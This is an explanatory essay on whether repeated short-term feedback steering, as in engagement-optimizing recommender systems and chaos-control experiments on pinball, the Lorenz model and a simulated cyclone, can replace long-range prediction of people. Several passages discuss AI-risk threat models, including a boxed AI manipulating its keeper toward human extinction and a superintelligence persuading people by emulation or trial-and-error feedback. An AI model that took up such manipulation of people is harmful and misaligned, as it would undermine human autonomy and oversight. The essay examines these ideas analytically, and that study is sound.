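# Engagement optimization in recommender systems: can repeated short-term steering replace long-range prediction of people?

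## The chaos objection and the answer from feedback

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user of an online service sees, such as posts on Facebook, videos on TikTok and YouTube, or products on Amazon. Many recommender systems use engagement optimization, which means they estimate how likely a user is to click, like, reply to or keep watching each item, and show the items with the highest estimates first. This method does not require predicting what a user will be like in a year.

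Some writers on AI risk argue that people are chaotic in the mathematical sense, so even an arbitrarily intelligent machine could not predict them far ahead, and that this limits how far a machine could influence them. The reply is that a system doesn't need long-range forecasts if it keeps measuring and correcting. Recommender systems have done this with billions of people for years, so their record is a useful test of the reply.

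### How a feed chooses what to show

Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, describe a process of four stages. The platform removes items that break its rules. A quick filter then picks candidates from a pool that can run to billions of items, a ranking stage gives each candidate a score, and a last pass reorders the results, for example so that one source does not fill the screen. Ranking is the stage that matters most here. In its traditional form, a model estimates the probability of each possible reaction and adds the estimates up with fixed weights:

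$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_k w_k\,P(\text{user } u \text{ does } k \mid u \text{ sees item } i)$$

Here *k* runs over reactions such as a like or a reply, and the platform sets the weights. Estimating the probabilities is called click-through prediction, even when the reaction isn't a click. As an invented example, suppose a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.15, which beats the 0.12 of a post with a 12% chance of a like and no chance of a reply.

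Recommender systems optimize for engagement, which is measured activity such as clicks, likes, replies, watch time and return visits. A company presumably cares more about revenue and keeping users over the years. But the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that nobody has a good way to connect the choice of one post, for one user at one moment, to those long-term goals. Engagement is easier to use because the system records within moments whether the user reacted to each post in the feed.

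The predictions contain surprisingly little psychology. The system looks at how similar users reacted to similar posts, and it judges similarity mostly from past behaviour, of which it has a great deal. By Narayanan's estimate, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos. Even so, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay puts this down to people being hard to predict, and adds that the same algorithms are accurate in the aggregate. (A low rate does not by itself mean bad prediction. A model that gives a post a 1% chance and turns out right 1% of the time is doing its job. But it clearly cannot find, on demand, a post that a given person is sure to react to.)

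A recommender predicts what a user will do, displays items, measures what the user did, retrains on the new data, and predicts again. This is a closed loop, because each action depends on measurements of what earlier actions did. A thermostat works the same way. A boiler on a timer runs in open loop, following a schedule that somebody set in advance from a forecast, even if the weather turns out to be warm. Advertising reinforces the recommender's loop because, as Moehring and colleagues note, more engagement yields more data for targeting ads, which gives the platform more reason to maximize engagement.

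A system's horizon is how far into the future it predicts, or counts results towards its objective. A system that optimizes only the immediate result of each action is myopic. Its horizon may be a few seconds while the feedback loop runs for a decade, and effects can accumulate over that decade even though no part of the system has a horizon that long.

### Chaos and the length of a forecast

Chaos is deterministic motion in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so that forecasts fail after a limited time. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate of that growth. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance δ₀ apart, the distance after a time *t* is roughly

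$$\delta(t)\approx\delta_0\,e^{\lambda t}$$

and a forecast that can tolerate an error of size Δ lasts for about

$$T\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

The length of a useful forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. In a system whose errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about ten days, and another factor of a thousand adds about ten more.

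Some systems may be even harder to predict. In the simple model of chaos that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963, a forecaster can predict as far ahead as desired if the initial error is small enough. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* describes his later paper on fluids that move on many scales at once, from small eddies to large currents. In that paper, Lorenz proposed that no improvement in the initial measurement can extend the forecast beyond a certain finite time.

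The statistics of a chaotic system often remain predictable. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give the standard example of weather simulations, which work well for a few days but after about ten days do worse than the historical climate of the place. A forecaster who has no idea whether it will rain on the 14th of July can still describe a typical July. In some chaotic systems, though, the statistics also drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

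### The objection

Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson wrote that post as part of an investigation for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. They wanted to test the assumption that a superintelligence would have practically unlimited power. They use "superintelligence" to mean a mind of arbitrarily high ability, bound only by the laws of physics.

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) starts from a story about an AI in a box. The AI makes a remark to its keeper, the keeper uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person, and a chain of events too intricate for any human to follow ends with nanofactories and everyone's death. Heninger and Johnson call such a plan ridiculous because some step will interact with a chaotic process, and nobody can calculate past that point. They seem to be right. They also admit that they know the story only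 from conversation and that many people's views on AI safety don't depend on it.

Their broader claim is that tasks differ in how far skill can exceed the human level. Humans already play tic-tac-toe about as well as possible, while chess engines play far better than any human. For pinball, Heninger (2023) calculated that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce off a disk, so no one can plan several bounces ahead. Extra intelligence helps little where success depends on predicting chaotic motion. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman had made a similar argument in 2022 about long-term goals in general. Heninger and Johnson do not conclude that the advantage disappears, because good rules of thumb for a chaotic system are hard to find and a more intelligent mind might find better ones.

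Heninger and Johnson argue that even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would stop matching the original's chaotic activity within about a second. How well this holds up depends on the measurements used. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reports that uncertainty in brain recordings doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds during an epileptic seizure. At that rate, an error grows only four- to tenfold in a second, and a copy that began with an error of one part in a million would stay close for several seconds. In guinea pig brainstem cells, uncertainty doubles much faster, every 5 to 10 milliseconds. That is at least a hundred doublings in a second, enough for the error in any measurement to overwhelm the prediction. The one-second limit therefore holds if this faster chaos spreads through the parts of the brain that govern behaviour, which Heninger and Johnson say is unsettled.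 Recordings of normal brain activity are hard to tell apart from noise.

A superintelligence could manipulate somebody by emulating that person, trying thousands of messages on the emulation, and sending the one that worked. AI Impacts reasons that if the emulation is impossible, so is this kind of persuasion. On the same page, it also suggests that the ceiling on manipulation may be fairly low. It proposes checking this against the most effective brainwashing that humans have managed on each other, but had not yet done so.

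The argument is valid, but it rules out only persuasion that relies on emulating a person. A recommender system instead tries messages on millions of real people and keeps what worked. Heninger and Johnson partly allow for this when they say that emulation is probably not the way to reach the ceiling. They also accept that some human behaviour is predictable long in advance, either because the relevant part of the brain isn't behaving chaotically or because its statistics are stable.

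A later essay, *The Robot, the Puppet-master, and the Psychohistorian*, applies the chaos objection to steering itself. It uses the example of Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels who predicts the course of history and redirects it with small nudges. The essay argues that in the real world, the models would be wrong in ways that no updating could fix, gentle nudges would fail to keep events on a predictable course, and hard shoves would have even larger unintended consequences. If this were true in general, the answer from feedback would fail too. But the essay supports the claim with an analogy, and people can test whether nudges combined with measurement hold a particular system in place.

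### The answer from feedback

A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast because it turns on the heat whenever the room gets too cold. The answer from feedback applies the same reasoning to people.

Suppose again that errors double every day, and that a controller measures the system once a day and pushes it back towards the intended path, leaving some small residual error ε each time. The error grows to 2ε before the next correction and never gets further. This can go on indefinitely. To do as well for a year in open loop, from a single measurement on the first day, the planner would need that measurement to be better by a factor of 2³⁶⁵, or about 10¹¹⁰. More generally, with corrections at intervals of length τ, the error stays below

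$$\varepsilon\,e^{\lambda\tau}$$

and the length of the whole campaign has dropped out of the formula. In its strong form, then, the answer is that chaos is largely irrelevant to influence. The Lyapunov exponent fixes how often the controller has to act and puts no limit on how long it can stay in charge. Sensitivity may even help the controller, since a system that magnifies small errors also magnifies small pushes.

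Heninger and Johnson concede a good deal of this. Weather is chaotic, yet AI Impacts counts it as partly controllable, for instance by seeding clouds, so long as the controller adjusts its inputs daily to keep up with the growing uncertainty. *Chaos in Humans* also allows that people might be controllable even if they are not predictable, provided that the corrections come faster than the Lyapunov time (the time over which errors grow appreciably) and are of the same sort as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies.

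The second condition is harder to meet. If chaos carries uncertainty up from single atoms to behaviour, a controller would have to make corrections inside the skull with atomic precision, and AI Impacts concludes that complete control of a brain is impossible. If the small-scale noise instead averages out at some level in between, such as the firing of neurons, the disturbances that matter come from a person's surroundings, which an outsider can change. The feed is a fair part of those surroundings for somebody who spends three hours a day on a phone.

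Platforms want a cruder kind of control than holding a brain to a chosen sequence of neural firings, which a feed cannot do. The conditions for complete control are therefore little help in judging whether platforms can get what they want.

Still, the strong form of the answer is overstated, because the bound above assumes that the controller can measure the error and is strong enough to correct it. A feed records clicks within seconds, but it doesn't measure what its user will believe months later, so it can't correct drift in those beliefs. Its influence also competes with that of friends, work and the news, and the user can break the loop by putting the phone down.

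### What steering could achieve

How much forecasting a controller needs depends on its goal. The easiest case is *steering an average*, which means using repeated corrections to raise or maintain a statistic, such as minutes of use per day, across many people or moments. Feedback is enough here because the statistic is available immediately and it doesn't matter which people react. If a change raises the engagement rate from 1.0% to 1.1%, a billion displayed posts produce a million more reactions, even though each person remains about as unpredictable as before.

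Changing *lasting preferences or beliefs* is harder. A preference shift is a lasting change in what a user likes or chooses, caused by what the system showed. User activity is a poor measure of it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) observe in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that platforms infer what users want from what they do, although many users seem to regret the time they spend. Somebody who watches forty videos in a row may have acquired a new taste, or may just be tired. To tell which, a researcher has to ask people directly or check whether the change persists after they stop seeing the feed that produced it.

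*Steering to an endpoint* means bringing about one specified outcome for a given person or event at a distant date, such as a particular voter backing a particular candidate three years from now. Errors no longer cancel, because there is only one case. Optimists about steering have a reply, which If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* illustrates with the chess engine Stockfish. A human opponent cannot foresee its moves but can easily foresee that it will win. The example is a good one, but a win covers an enormous number of final positions, on a board where both players see everything and the rules never change. Forcing checkmate on a named square at move 40 would be far harder, even for Stockfish. The width of the target therefore matters as much as the skill of whoever is steering, and the "precise, long-term control" of a person that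 Heninger and Johnson say chaos makes harder is a very narrow target.

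## Pinball and simulated weather: controlling systems that cannot be forecast

One dispute over whether control needs prediction concerns a pinball machine. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), an essay for AI Impacts, reduces the game to three disks at the top of the board, each with a radius of 2 cm and separated by 5 cm gaps. The board is flat and frictionless, the ball moves at a constant speed, and the player tries to keep it bouncing among the disks for as long as possible. A real machine is messier and harder to predict, so a limit on forecasting the simple game should also apply to the real one.

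### Twelve bounces

Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance *db*₀ apart. A ball whose path is off-centre by *b* strikes the disk at an angle θ, where *b* = *R* sin θ, and it leaves at an angle of 2θ to the line it came in on. Because the surface is curved, the two balls strike it at slightly different angles and leave on paths that differ by 2*dθ*. By the time they have crossed the gap *L* to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

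$$db_1 \ge 2L\,d\theta = \frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,db_0 \ge \frac{2L}{R}\,db_0 = 5\,db_0$$

The distance between the paths grows at least fivefold with each bounce. Glancing hits spread the paths faster, and Heninger leaves out errors in the ball's velocity, which would make the prediction worse. After twelve bounces the distance has grown by a factor of at least 5¹², or about 2.4 × 10⁸. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the diameter of an atom, has become at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit a disk dead centre while the other missed it.

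Better equipment extends the prediction very little. A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre gives about three predictable bounces, and one a million times more accurate gives about twelve. Beyond that, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents further improvement, because fixing the ball's position more tightly makes its velocity less certain. Treating the ball as a quantum wave doesn't help either, because the wave spreads at the same rate as the classical error. Heninger concludes, correctly given the assumptions, that no intelligence, however great, could predict the ball's path for more than twelve bounces.

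### Correcting at every bounce

If we put an electromagnet under the board and a camera measures where the ball is after each bounce, the magnet can move the ball back to its intended path each time. The ball then never strays much further from that path than five times the measurement error, however many times it bounces. With a camera accurate to 0.1 mm, that is half a millimetre.

A slower controller has a harder job. The table uses the same fivefold growth and varies the number of bounces between corrections.

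| Bounces between corrections | Error to correct, if each measurement is off by 0.1 mm | Measurement error allowed, if the ball must stay within 5 mm of its path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 mm | 1 mm |
| 2 | 2.5 mm | 0.2 mm |
| 3 | 12.5 mm | 0.04 mm |
| 4 | too late: the ball may have missed the disk | 0.008 mm |
| 12 | too late | 0.00000002 mm, a fifth of an atom's diameter |

The middle column also gives the size of the push the magnet has to deliver. A controller that acts less often therefore needs stronger pushes or more precise measurements. In the longest reply to the essay, a reader generalized this to say that speed of control, quality of prediction and strength of intervention can substitute for one another. The reader's example was the tokamak, a fusion device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. The plasma is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but fairly simple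 controllers can hold it because they react so fast.

But the substitution has limits. In the fourth row, no magnet of ordinary strength can bring the ball back, because it may have left the disks by the time the controller checks its position.

### Who won the pinball argument

The critics' main complaint was that predicting a pinball and playing pinball well are different skills. Heninger had moved from one to the other by claiming that a player who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. Expert players are a counterexample, and his own essay describes how they do it. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at one particular ramp that scores well and returns the ball to the flippers, and do the same again. They stay away from the parts of the board where the motion is chaotic. (He finds the result boring to watch, and guesses that designers made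 some ramps release extra balls in order to bring the chaos back.)

Expert pinball players could control the ball long before anyone argued about superintelligence. From the 1940s, many American cities banned pinball as a form of gambling. According to *Pinball Wizardry* (2018), a set of slides on the game's history, New York lifted its ban in 1976 after a player testified by playing a game and calling his shots before he made them. For each shot, he had to predict the ball's path a second or two ahead. One critic of the essay claimed, without giving evidence, that the best players can go for days without losing a ball and stop only from exhaustion.

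Skill helps far more on the ramp than among the disks. Among the disks, ten times the precision adds about 1.4 bounces. On the ramp, a player who misses once in a hundred shots averages about a hundred shots per ball, and one who misses once in a thousand averages about a thousand. Because there is a limit to how much skill can help among the disks, good players keep the ball away from them. In its survey of AI safety arguments, AI Impacts similarly accepts that a machine could beat humans at pinball by reacting faster or by avoiding the most chaotic areas.

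The original claim still holds in part. In the stripped-down game, the player launches the ball and cannot touch it again until it leaves the disks, so the limit on prediction also limits control, however skilled the player is. The critics avoid this limit by changing the game, with a magnet, extra flippers, or a credit card to open the back of the machine and switch on operator mode. That seems fair, since an agent that really wanted a high score would have no reason to respect the rules. But magnets and cameras are equipment, and a reader who sided with Heninger pointed out that a machine needs measurements and some means of acting, however intelligent it is. Chaos makes an agent's access to the ball matter more than its ability to predict the ball's path.

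### Waiting for the right orbit

Physicists have studied the control of chaos since 1990, when Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method that works with very small pushes. Their method builds on the fact that a chaotic system typically has infinitely many periodic orbits, paths that would repeat forever if the system were exactly on one. These orbits are all unstable, so the system follows one for a while, drifts off, and later passes close to another. On Heninger's board, a ball bouncing straight back and forth between two disks is on such an orbit.

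The experimenter first records the state once per cycle, each time the system passes a chosen checkpoint. The record reveals where the desired orbit crosses the checkpoint, how fast nearby crossings move away from it, and how a small change in some adjustable setting, such as a voltage, shifts the next crossing. Then the experimenter waits. Sooner or later the system wanders close to the desired orbit by itself, and from then on the controller adjusts the setting once per cycle. In one dimension, with *x*ₙ for the *n*th crossing, *x*\* for the orbit's own crossing and *δp*ₙ for the adjustment,

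$$x_{n+1}-x^* \approx \Lambda\,(x_n-x^*) + g\,\delta p_n$$

Here Λ is the factor by which an error grows in one cycle, and *g* is the sensitivity of the next crossing to the setting. Choosing

$$\delta p_n = -\frac{\Lambda}{g}\,(x_n-x^*)$$

makes the right-hand side zero, so the next crossing should land on the orbit. It will miss slightly, because of noise and because the equation is an approximation, and the next adjustment deals with the miss.

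The controller predicts only one cycle ahead, and it needs no model of the system beyond what happens at the checkpoint. Its pushes can be tiny because it waits until the system comes within reach of one. A controller that can push only half as hard can still work, but it has to wait longer.

The drawback is that a controller of this kind can only hold the system on an orbit it already visits, and cannot send it along a newly designed path. Experimenters have used this method and a related one on turbulent fluids, oscillating chemical reactions and heart tissue. However, *Applications of Chaos* recalls an earlier survey of the uses of chaos theory as a whole, which found a few successes but mostly overhyped dead ends. It adds a humbler use, which is knowing when to stop trying to solve a problem.

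### One wing of the butterfly

John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to found computer weather forecasting, is supposed to have wanted to predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* traces the saying to a paraphrase by the physicist Freeman Dyson in 1988. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz’s butterfly attractor*, tried it on Lorenz's 1963 model:

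$$\frac{dx}{dt}=10(y-x),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=28x-y-xz,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z$$

The solution looks like a butterfly when plotted in three dimensions. *x* is mostly positive on one wing and mostly negative on the other. The state circles one wing for a while, then crosses to the other at irregular times. Miyoshi and Sun aimed to keep the state on one wing.

They ran one copy of the model as "nature" and hid it from the controller. The controller received measurements of *x*, *y* and *z* every eight time steps, each with a typical error of 1.4. One loop around a wing takes about 75 steps, so the controller got about nine measurements per loop. It used them to maintain three slightly different estimates of the current state, a small version of the ensembles that weather services use. This reduced the typical error to 0.32.

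After each measurement, the controller ran all three estimates forward, by about four loops in the most successful setting. If all three stayed on the chosen wing, the controller did nothing. If any crossed over, the controller gave nature a small push at each of the next seven steps, then measured again. It chose the direction of the push by comparing a forecast that crossed with one that stayed. Pushes in random directions did not work.

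With pushes of size 0.05, the state stayed on one wing for the whole run in 39 of 40 runs. Each run lasted 8,000 steps, or more than a hundred loops. A push of 0.05 is less than a tenth of the distance that the state travels in one step, and less than 4% of the typical measurement error. (Seven pushes in a row can add up to 0.35, about as large as the error in the controller's estimate, so the intervention is less negligible than the single figure suggests.)

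Planning the same run in open loop, with every adjustment fixed in advance, would be hopeless because small errors grow too fast. The Lorenz model's Lyapunov exponent, which measures this growth, is about 0.9 per hundred steps. Errors grow about fifteenfold over the four loops of one forecast, which leaves the forecast usable, but they grow by a factor of about 10³¹ over 8,000 steps.

Extra force did not help. With all three variables measured, pushes of 0.02 were too weak and succeeded in only 2 of 40 runs, but pushes of 0.5, which are larger than the state's own movement in a step, succeeded in just 21. Small pushes worked largely by adding up. Many failed to prevent the crossing that had triggered them, but control became much worse when Miyoshi and Sun left out these apparent failures. False alarms, where the system would have stayed on the wing without a push, did no harm when the pushes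 were small. When the pushes were large, both the false alarms and the pushes that failed to prevent a crossing did harm.

The controller did better when it measured only *x*, even though its estimates were nearly three times less accurate. It succeeded in all 40 runs for every push size from 0.03 to 0.1. A likely reason is that less certain estimates produce more varied forecasts, so at least one is more likely to give early warning of a crossing.

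The controller still needed forecasts. When they covered fewer than about two and a half loops, it rarely succeeded. Miyoshi and Sun suggest that the minimum forecast length may be the average time a crossing takes to develop, about 2.3 loops. So their experiment supports only a moderate version of the answer from feedback, in which repeated short forecasts replace a long one.

### Shorter forecasts, harder pushes

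The minimum turned out to belong to the method. Sawada (2024), in *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems*, repeated the experiment with a controller that chooses its pushes differently. Weather services already have a standard calculation, the ensemble Kalman filter, for adjusting an estimate to fit a new measurement. Sawada fed the same calculation a fictitious measurement from the end of the forecast, saying that the state was on the desired wing. The adjustment that would make the estimate fit this fiction is the push to apply. In effect the controller minimizes

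$$\text{size of the push} + \text{weight}\times\text{distance from the target at the end of the forecast}$$

with both terms squared and scaled for uncertainty. Sawada tried forecasts of 10, 50, 100 and 300 steps. With enough weight on the target, the controller could hold the wing with forecasts shorter than 200 steps, where the earlier method had failed. But as the forecasts got shorter, the pushes had to get larger.

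The reason is that pushes grow as errors do, by about fifteenfold on average over 300 steps but by little more than half over 50. A controller that detects trouble early can therefore use a smaller push than one that detects it late, because chaos has more time to amplify it. At 300 steps, Sawada's controller kept the state on its wing through 16,000 rounds of measurement with smaller pushes than the 2022 method, which sometimes failed.

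Longer forecasts also had drawbacks. In one setting with 300-step forecasts and a heavy weight on the target, the controller drove the state off the butterfly altogether. When long forecasts worked, the state settled into a nearly regular loop with *x* between 6.5 and 10.5, while shorter forecasts let it roam over more of the wing. By keeping the state in this loop, the controller made long-range prediction possible. Someone who knew that the controller would stay on could say roughly what *x* would be doing thousands of steps later, which nobody could say of the uncontrolled model.

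A myopic recommender system forecasts only a short way ahead. If people resembled the Lorenz model, it would have to push hard, because it could not wait for small influences to grow. Choosing everything that appears on the screen is a fairly strong push, at least on what the user does in the next few minutes.

### A simulated cyclone

A model with three equations is far simpler than the atmosphere. Attempts to weaken real storms began in 1961, when an aircraft dropped canisters of silver iodide into the wall of Hurricane Esther. The American programme that followed, Project STORMFURY, ran until the early 1980s without establishing a reliable effect.

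Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, applied Sawada's method to a storm in a detailed weather model. They believed it was the first use of this kind of control in a realistic atmospheric simulation. Every hour for three days, the controller took measurements, ran 100 forecasts one hour ahead, and chose where to remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air within 500 km of the storm's centre. The aim was to weaken the storm by raising its central pressure from about 955 to 960 hectopascals.

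The experiment had six versions, which differed in how much of the surface the controller could alter at once. The storm weakened in all but the most restricted version. Acting about 250 km from the centre worked best, because drier air there deprived the thunderstorms around the eye of moisture. In the versions that altered less of the surface, the area treated at once could be under 1,000 square kilometres. An earlier proposal to cool the sea surface would have needed to treat about a hundred times that area.

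Sawada and colleagues say they are not proposing a workable way to modify storms and did not aim to show that cyclones are controllable. They simulated one idealized storm and did not estimate a success rate. The controller had wind, humidity and temperature readings from a dense grid throughout the region, far more than any real observing network provides. It also used the same model that generated the storm, so the only uncertainty was about the storm's current state. Removing the vapour would mean cutting evaporation from the sea by roughly 25 to 50% in each treated patch, then moving the equipment to a new patch an hour later.

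Of these advantages, the perfect model is the most serious one to lose when trying to influence people. Feedback can correct a wrong forecast, but only if the controller can roughly predict which way a push will move the system. Random pushes in the Lorenz experiment were ineffective, even though they were as frequent and as strong as the others. A recommender system can learn the right direction by trial and error, at least for clicks.

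### How much a controller has to know

Every controller so far has depended on a stream of measurements, and there is an exact result about how large the stream must be. Kawan (2020), in *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer*, describes this result, the data-rate theorem, as classical. It applies to linear systems, in which each step multiplies errors by fixed factors λ₁, λ₂ and so on along different directions. A controller can stabilize such a system only if it receives information at a rate of at least

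$$R_{\min}=\sum_{|\lambda_i|>1}\log_2|\lambda_i|$$

bits per step. Only the directions in which errors grow count towards the sum.

In the pinball case, errors grow in one direction, by a factor of 5 per bounce. If the controller knows that the ball is somewhere in an interval, that interval is five times as wide by the next bounce. The controller can use a message of *R* bits to learn which of 2ᴿ equal pieces of the wider interval the ball is in. The uncertainty therefore shrinks from one bounce to the next only if 2ᴿ is more than 5, which requires more than about 2.3 bits per bounce. Seven bits every three bounces would be just enough, because errors grow 125-fold in that time and 2⁷ is 128.

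Over twelve bounces this comes to about 28 bits, which is also the difference in precision between the width of an atom and the radius of a disk. The open-loop and closed-loop players need the same amount of information. The open-loop player needs all of it at launch, in one impossibly fine measurement, while the closed-loop player gets 2.3 bits per bounce, which an ordinary camera can supply.

The theorem concerns holding a system to a particular state or path. Kawan studied the easier task of keeping a chaotic system inside a region, and proved for a certain class of systems that the minimum rate is bounded below by a difference:

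$$R \ge \text{total instability} - \text{instability that does not lead out of the region}$$

The player in Heninger's game has this easier kind of task, because the order in which the ball visits the disks doesn't matter. From any disk, the ball can go to either of the other two and stay in play. Loosely speaking, that freedom lowers the bound by one bit per bounce, from about 2.3 bits to about 1.3.

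Sometimes the bound falls to zero. If the region contains an attractor, a set of states that the system settles into by itself, a controller only has to bring the system near it and can then stop measuring. For example, the state of the Lorenz system stays on the full butterfly forever without any control, wandering unpredictably over both wings. Keeping it on one wing takes some information, and keeping it on a chosen path on that wing takes more. Kawan showed that the bound is exact in two extreme cases and left the cases in between open.

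Nobody can yet calculate such a rate for a person, because nobody has measured how fast small differences in someone's tastes or opinions grow, or whether they grow at all. It is easier to estimate how much information a recommender receives. If a user reacts to 1% of posts, a yes-or-no record of reactions carries at most about 0.08 bits per post, or 80 bits per thousand posts. Watch time and scrolling speed add more. That may be plenty to keep a habit within a broad range, such as opening the app most days, especially if the habit is already stable. It is much less likely to be enough to steer a belief, because clicks carry little information about beliefs.

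## When short forecasts can replace long ones: a decision model

The magnet under the pinball board could easily correct the ball after every bounce. Most decisions take more time or money to revise. If a relief organization sends its trucks to Georgia on Monday and the hurricane turns, it can move them to the Carolinas on Thursday, but it pays for the fuel and loses three days. An accurate forecast on Monday would have saved both. The economists Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, worked out how much a long-range forecast is worth to someone who will get a better short-range one later.

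Millner and Heyen were arguing against the assumption that forecasts of the distant future must be valuable because the distant future is so uncertain. *Valuing predictability* (2017), an earlier version of their work, retells a story from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who was a military weather forecaster in the Second World War. Statisticians in his group found that the forecasts for the following month did no better than chance, and the forecasters asked to stop making them. The reply was roughly that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes".

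### Tracking a moving target

In each period, the decision-maker chooses a number *X*, such as how far up the coast to keep the trucks. The best value for that period is the target, θ, which changes over time. The loss in each period is

$$\tfrac12\,(X_{\text{new}}-\theta)^2+\tfrac12\,\alpha\,(X_{\text{new}}-X_{\text{old}})^2$$

The first term is the penalty for missing the target, and the second is the penalty for moving, scaled by α. Because the model squares the distance moved, one large move adds a bigger penalty than several small ones covering the same distance. Moving 10 units at once adds 50α, while ten moves of 1 unit add 5α in total. This assumption favours long forecasts, because early warning allows a large move to be split into smaller ones.

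At the end of each period, the decision-maker receives a new forecast of the target for every future period. Each forecast equals the true value plus a random error, and its precision is one divided by the variance of that error. Precision depends on the lead time, or how far ahead the forecast is made. When a new forecast arrives, its precision adds to that of the existing belief. If a dispatcher's belief about Friday has precision λ, a forecast of Friday with precision τ raises it to λ + τ. An imprecise forecast on Monday therefore does limited harm if a precise one follows on Thursday.

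The decision-maker minimizes the total loss over all future periods, with each period counting β times as much as the one before it (β is slightly less than 1). The best choice turns out to be a weighted average:

$$X_{\text{new}}=a\,X_{\text{old}}+b_0\mu_0+b_1\mu_1+b_2\mu_2+\dots,\qquad b_t=\frac{a}{\alpha}(a\beta)^t$$

Here μₜ is the decision-maker's best guess of the target *t* periods from now, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with α. The weights add up to 1.

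When moving carries no penalty, *a* is zero and all the weight falls on μ₀, the target for the current period. The decision-maker moves to that target and has no reason to prepare for next month's move, which will also carry no penalty, so short forecasts replace long ones perfectly. As α rises, the decision-maker moves less and gives relatively more weight to future targets.

### A worked example

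Suppose the target has been at 0 for a long time, then jumps to 10 and stays there. The decision-maker expects no change until a forecast reveals the jump, and the forecasts are perfect within their range. If we ignore discounting (β = 1), then

$$a=\frac{1+2\alpha-\sqrt{1+4\alpha}}{2\alpha}$$

For α = 2 this gives *a* = ½, and the weights on the current and later targets are ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on. Someone who learns of the jump at the start of the period when it happens moves to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. Someone who learns one period earlier moves to 2.5 before the jump. The table gives the total loss in each case.

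| Range of the forecasts | Moving is free (α = 0) | α = 2 | α = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: learns of the jump after the first miss | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| 1 period: learns just in time | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 periods | 0 | 37.5 | 77.8 |
| 3 periods | 0 | 34.4 | 67.9 |
| 4 periods | 0 | 33.6 | 63.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 33.3 | 60 |

At α = 2, each extra period of warning is worth a quarter as much as the one before. Long forecasts matter more when moving carries a larger penalty. At α = 6, the gains fade more slowly. Unlimited foresight then cuts the loss by 40% compared with a one-period forecast, but a four-period forecast achieves about nine tenths of that reduction.

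These adjustment costs are high. Millner and Heyen calculate in their appendix that a decision-maker with α above 1.5 follows less than 20% of the variation in the target, and one with α above 3 less than 10%.

### How much long forecasts add

A single jump is a special case. A 2018 draft of *Prediction*, by Millner and Heyen, addresses the question more generally by giving the decision-maker a fixed budget of precision to divide among all lead times.

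They first calculated the value of a tiny improvement in the forecast at one lead time, as if no other forecast mattered. Discounting makes a distant forecast less valuable, but it also leaves more time to adjust with less effort, and there is more uncertainty for it to reduce. If uncertainty grows fast enough with distance, the improvement is worth more the further ahead it is, which gives some support to the general's view.

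The calculation leaves out the other forecasts that will arrive before the event. When Millner and Heyen included them, the decision-maker put most of the budget into forecasts one to four periods ahead. Very little went to forecasts beyond ten periods, even when adjustment costs were very high. I trust the direction of this result more than the exact numbers, because the result depends on how good the forecasts are. If the decision-maker's existing belief about the present is fifty times as precise as the whole forecast budget, no forecast changes much. Short forecasts then cannot make up for missing long ones, and the best mix shifts toward longer forecasts. Millner and Heyen consider that case unrealistic.

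Millner and Heyen also applied the model to forecasts of Atlantic hurricane tracks, which improved at every lead time between 1970 and 2015, and most of all at the longest. For a moderately flexible decision-maker, they attribute much of the gain in value to the smaller improvements at short range. Improvements beyond 48 hours contributed much to the gain only when α was above about 4, and even then those beyond 96 hours accounted for less than 15% of it. These values come from the model, and nobody measured what relief organizations actually saved.

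### When the target is a person, an opponent or a single event

The model assumes that the target never reacts to the decision-maker, just as a hurricane's path does not depend on where somebody moves trucks. Millner and Heyen therefore think the model suits individuals and firms better than large actors. A town adapting to climate change can take the climate as given, but the world as a whole cannot do so when deciding how much to emit.

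A feed that follows a user's interests fits part of the model very well. Switching to a different video takes almost no effort, so α is close to zero and the system needs information only about what the user wants now. But what the feed shows can change the user's interests. Following those interests is easier than the model implies if people come to like whatever they see, and harder if they get bored of it.

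Steering a user is a different problem from following one. In the model, the decision-maker sets *X* exactly but has to guess the target. A platform that wants someone to spend an hour a day on its app already knows the target, but it can only influence the person's habits, not set them. It has to forecast how the person will respond to that influence, whereas the effect of each action is already known in the model. So the result strongly supports the claim that a system can keep up with people without long forecasts, but it supports the same claim about steering only if the system has some other way to learn how its actions affect people.

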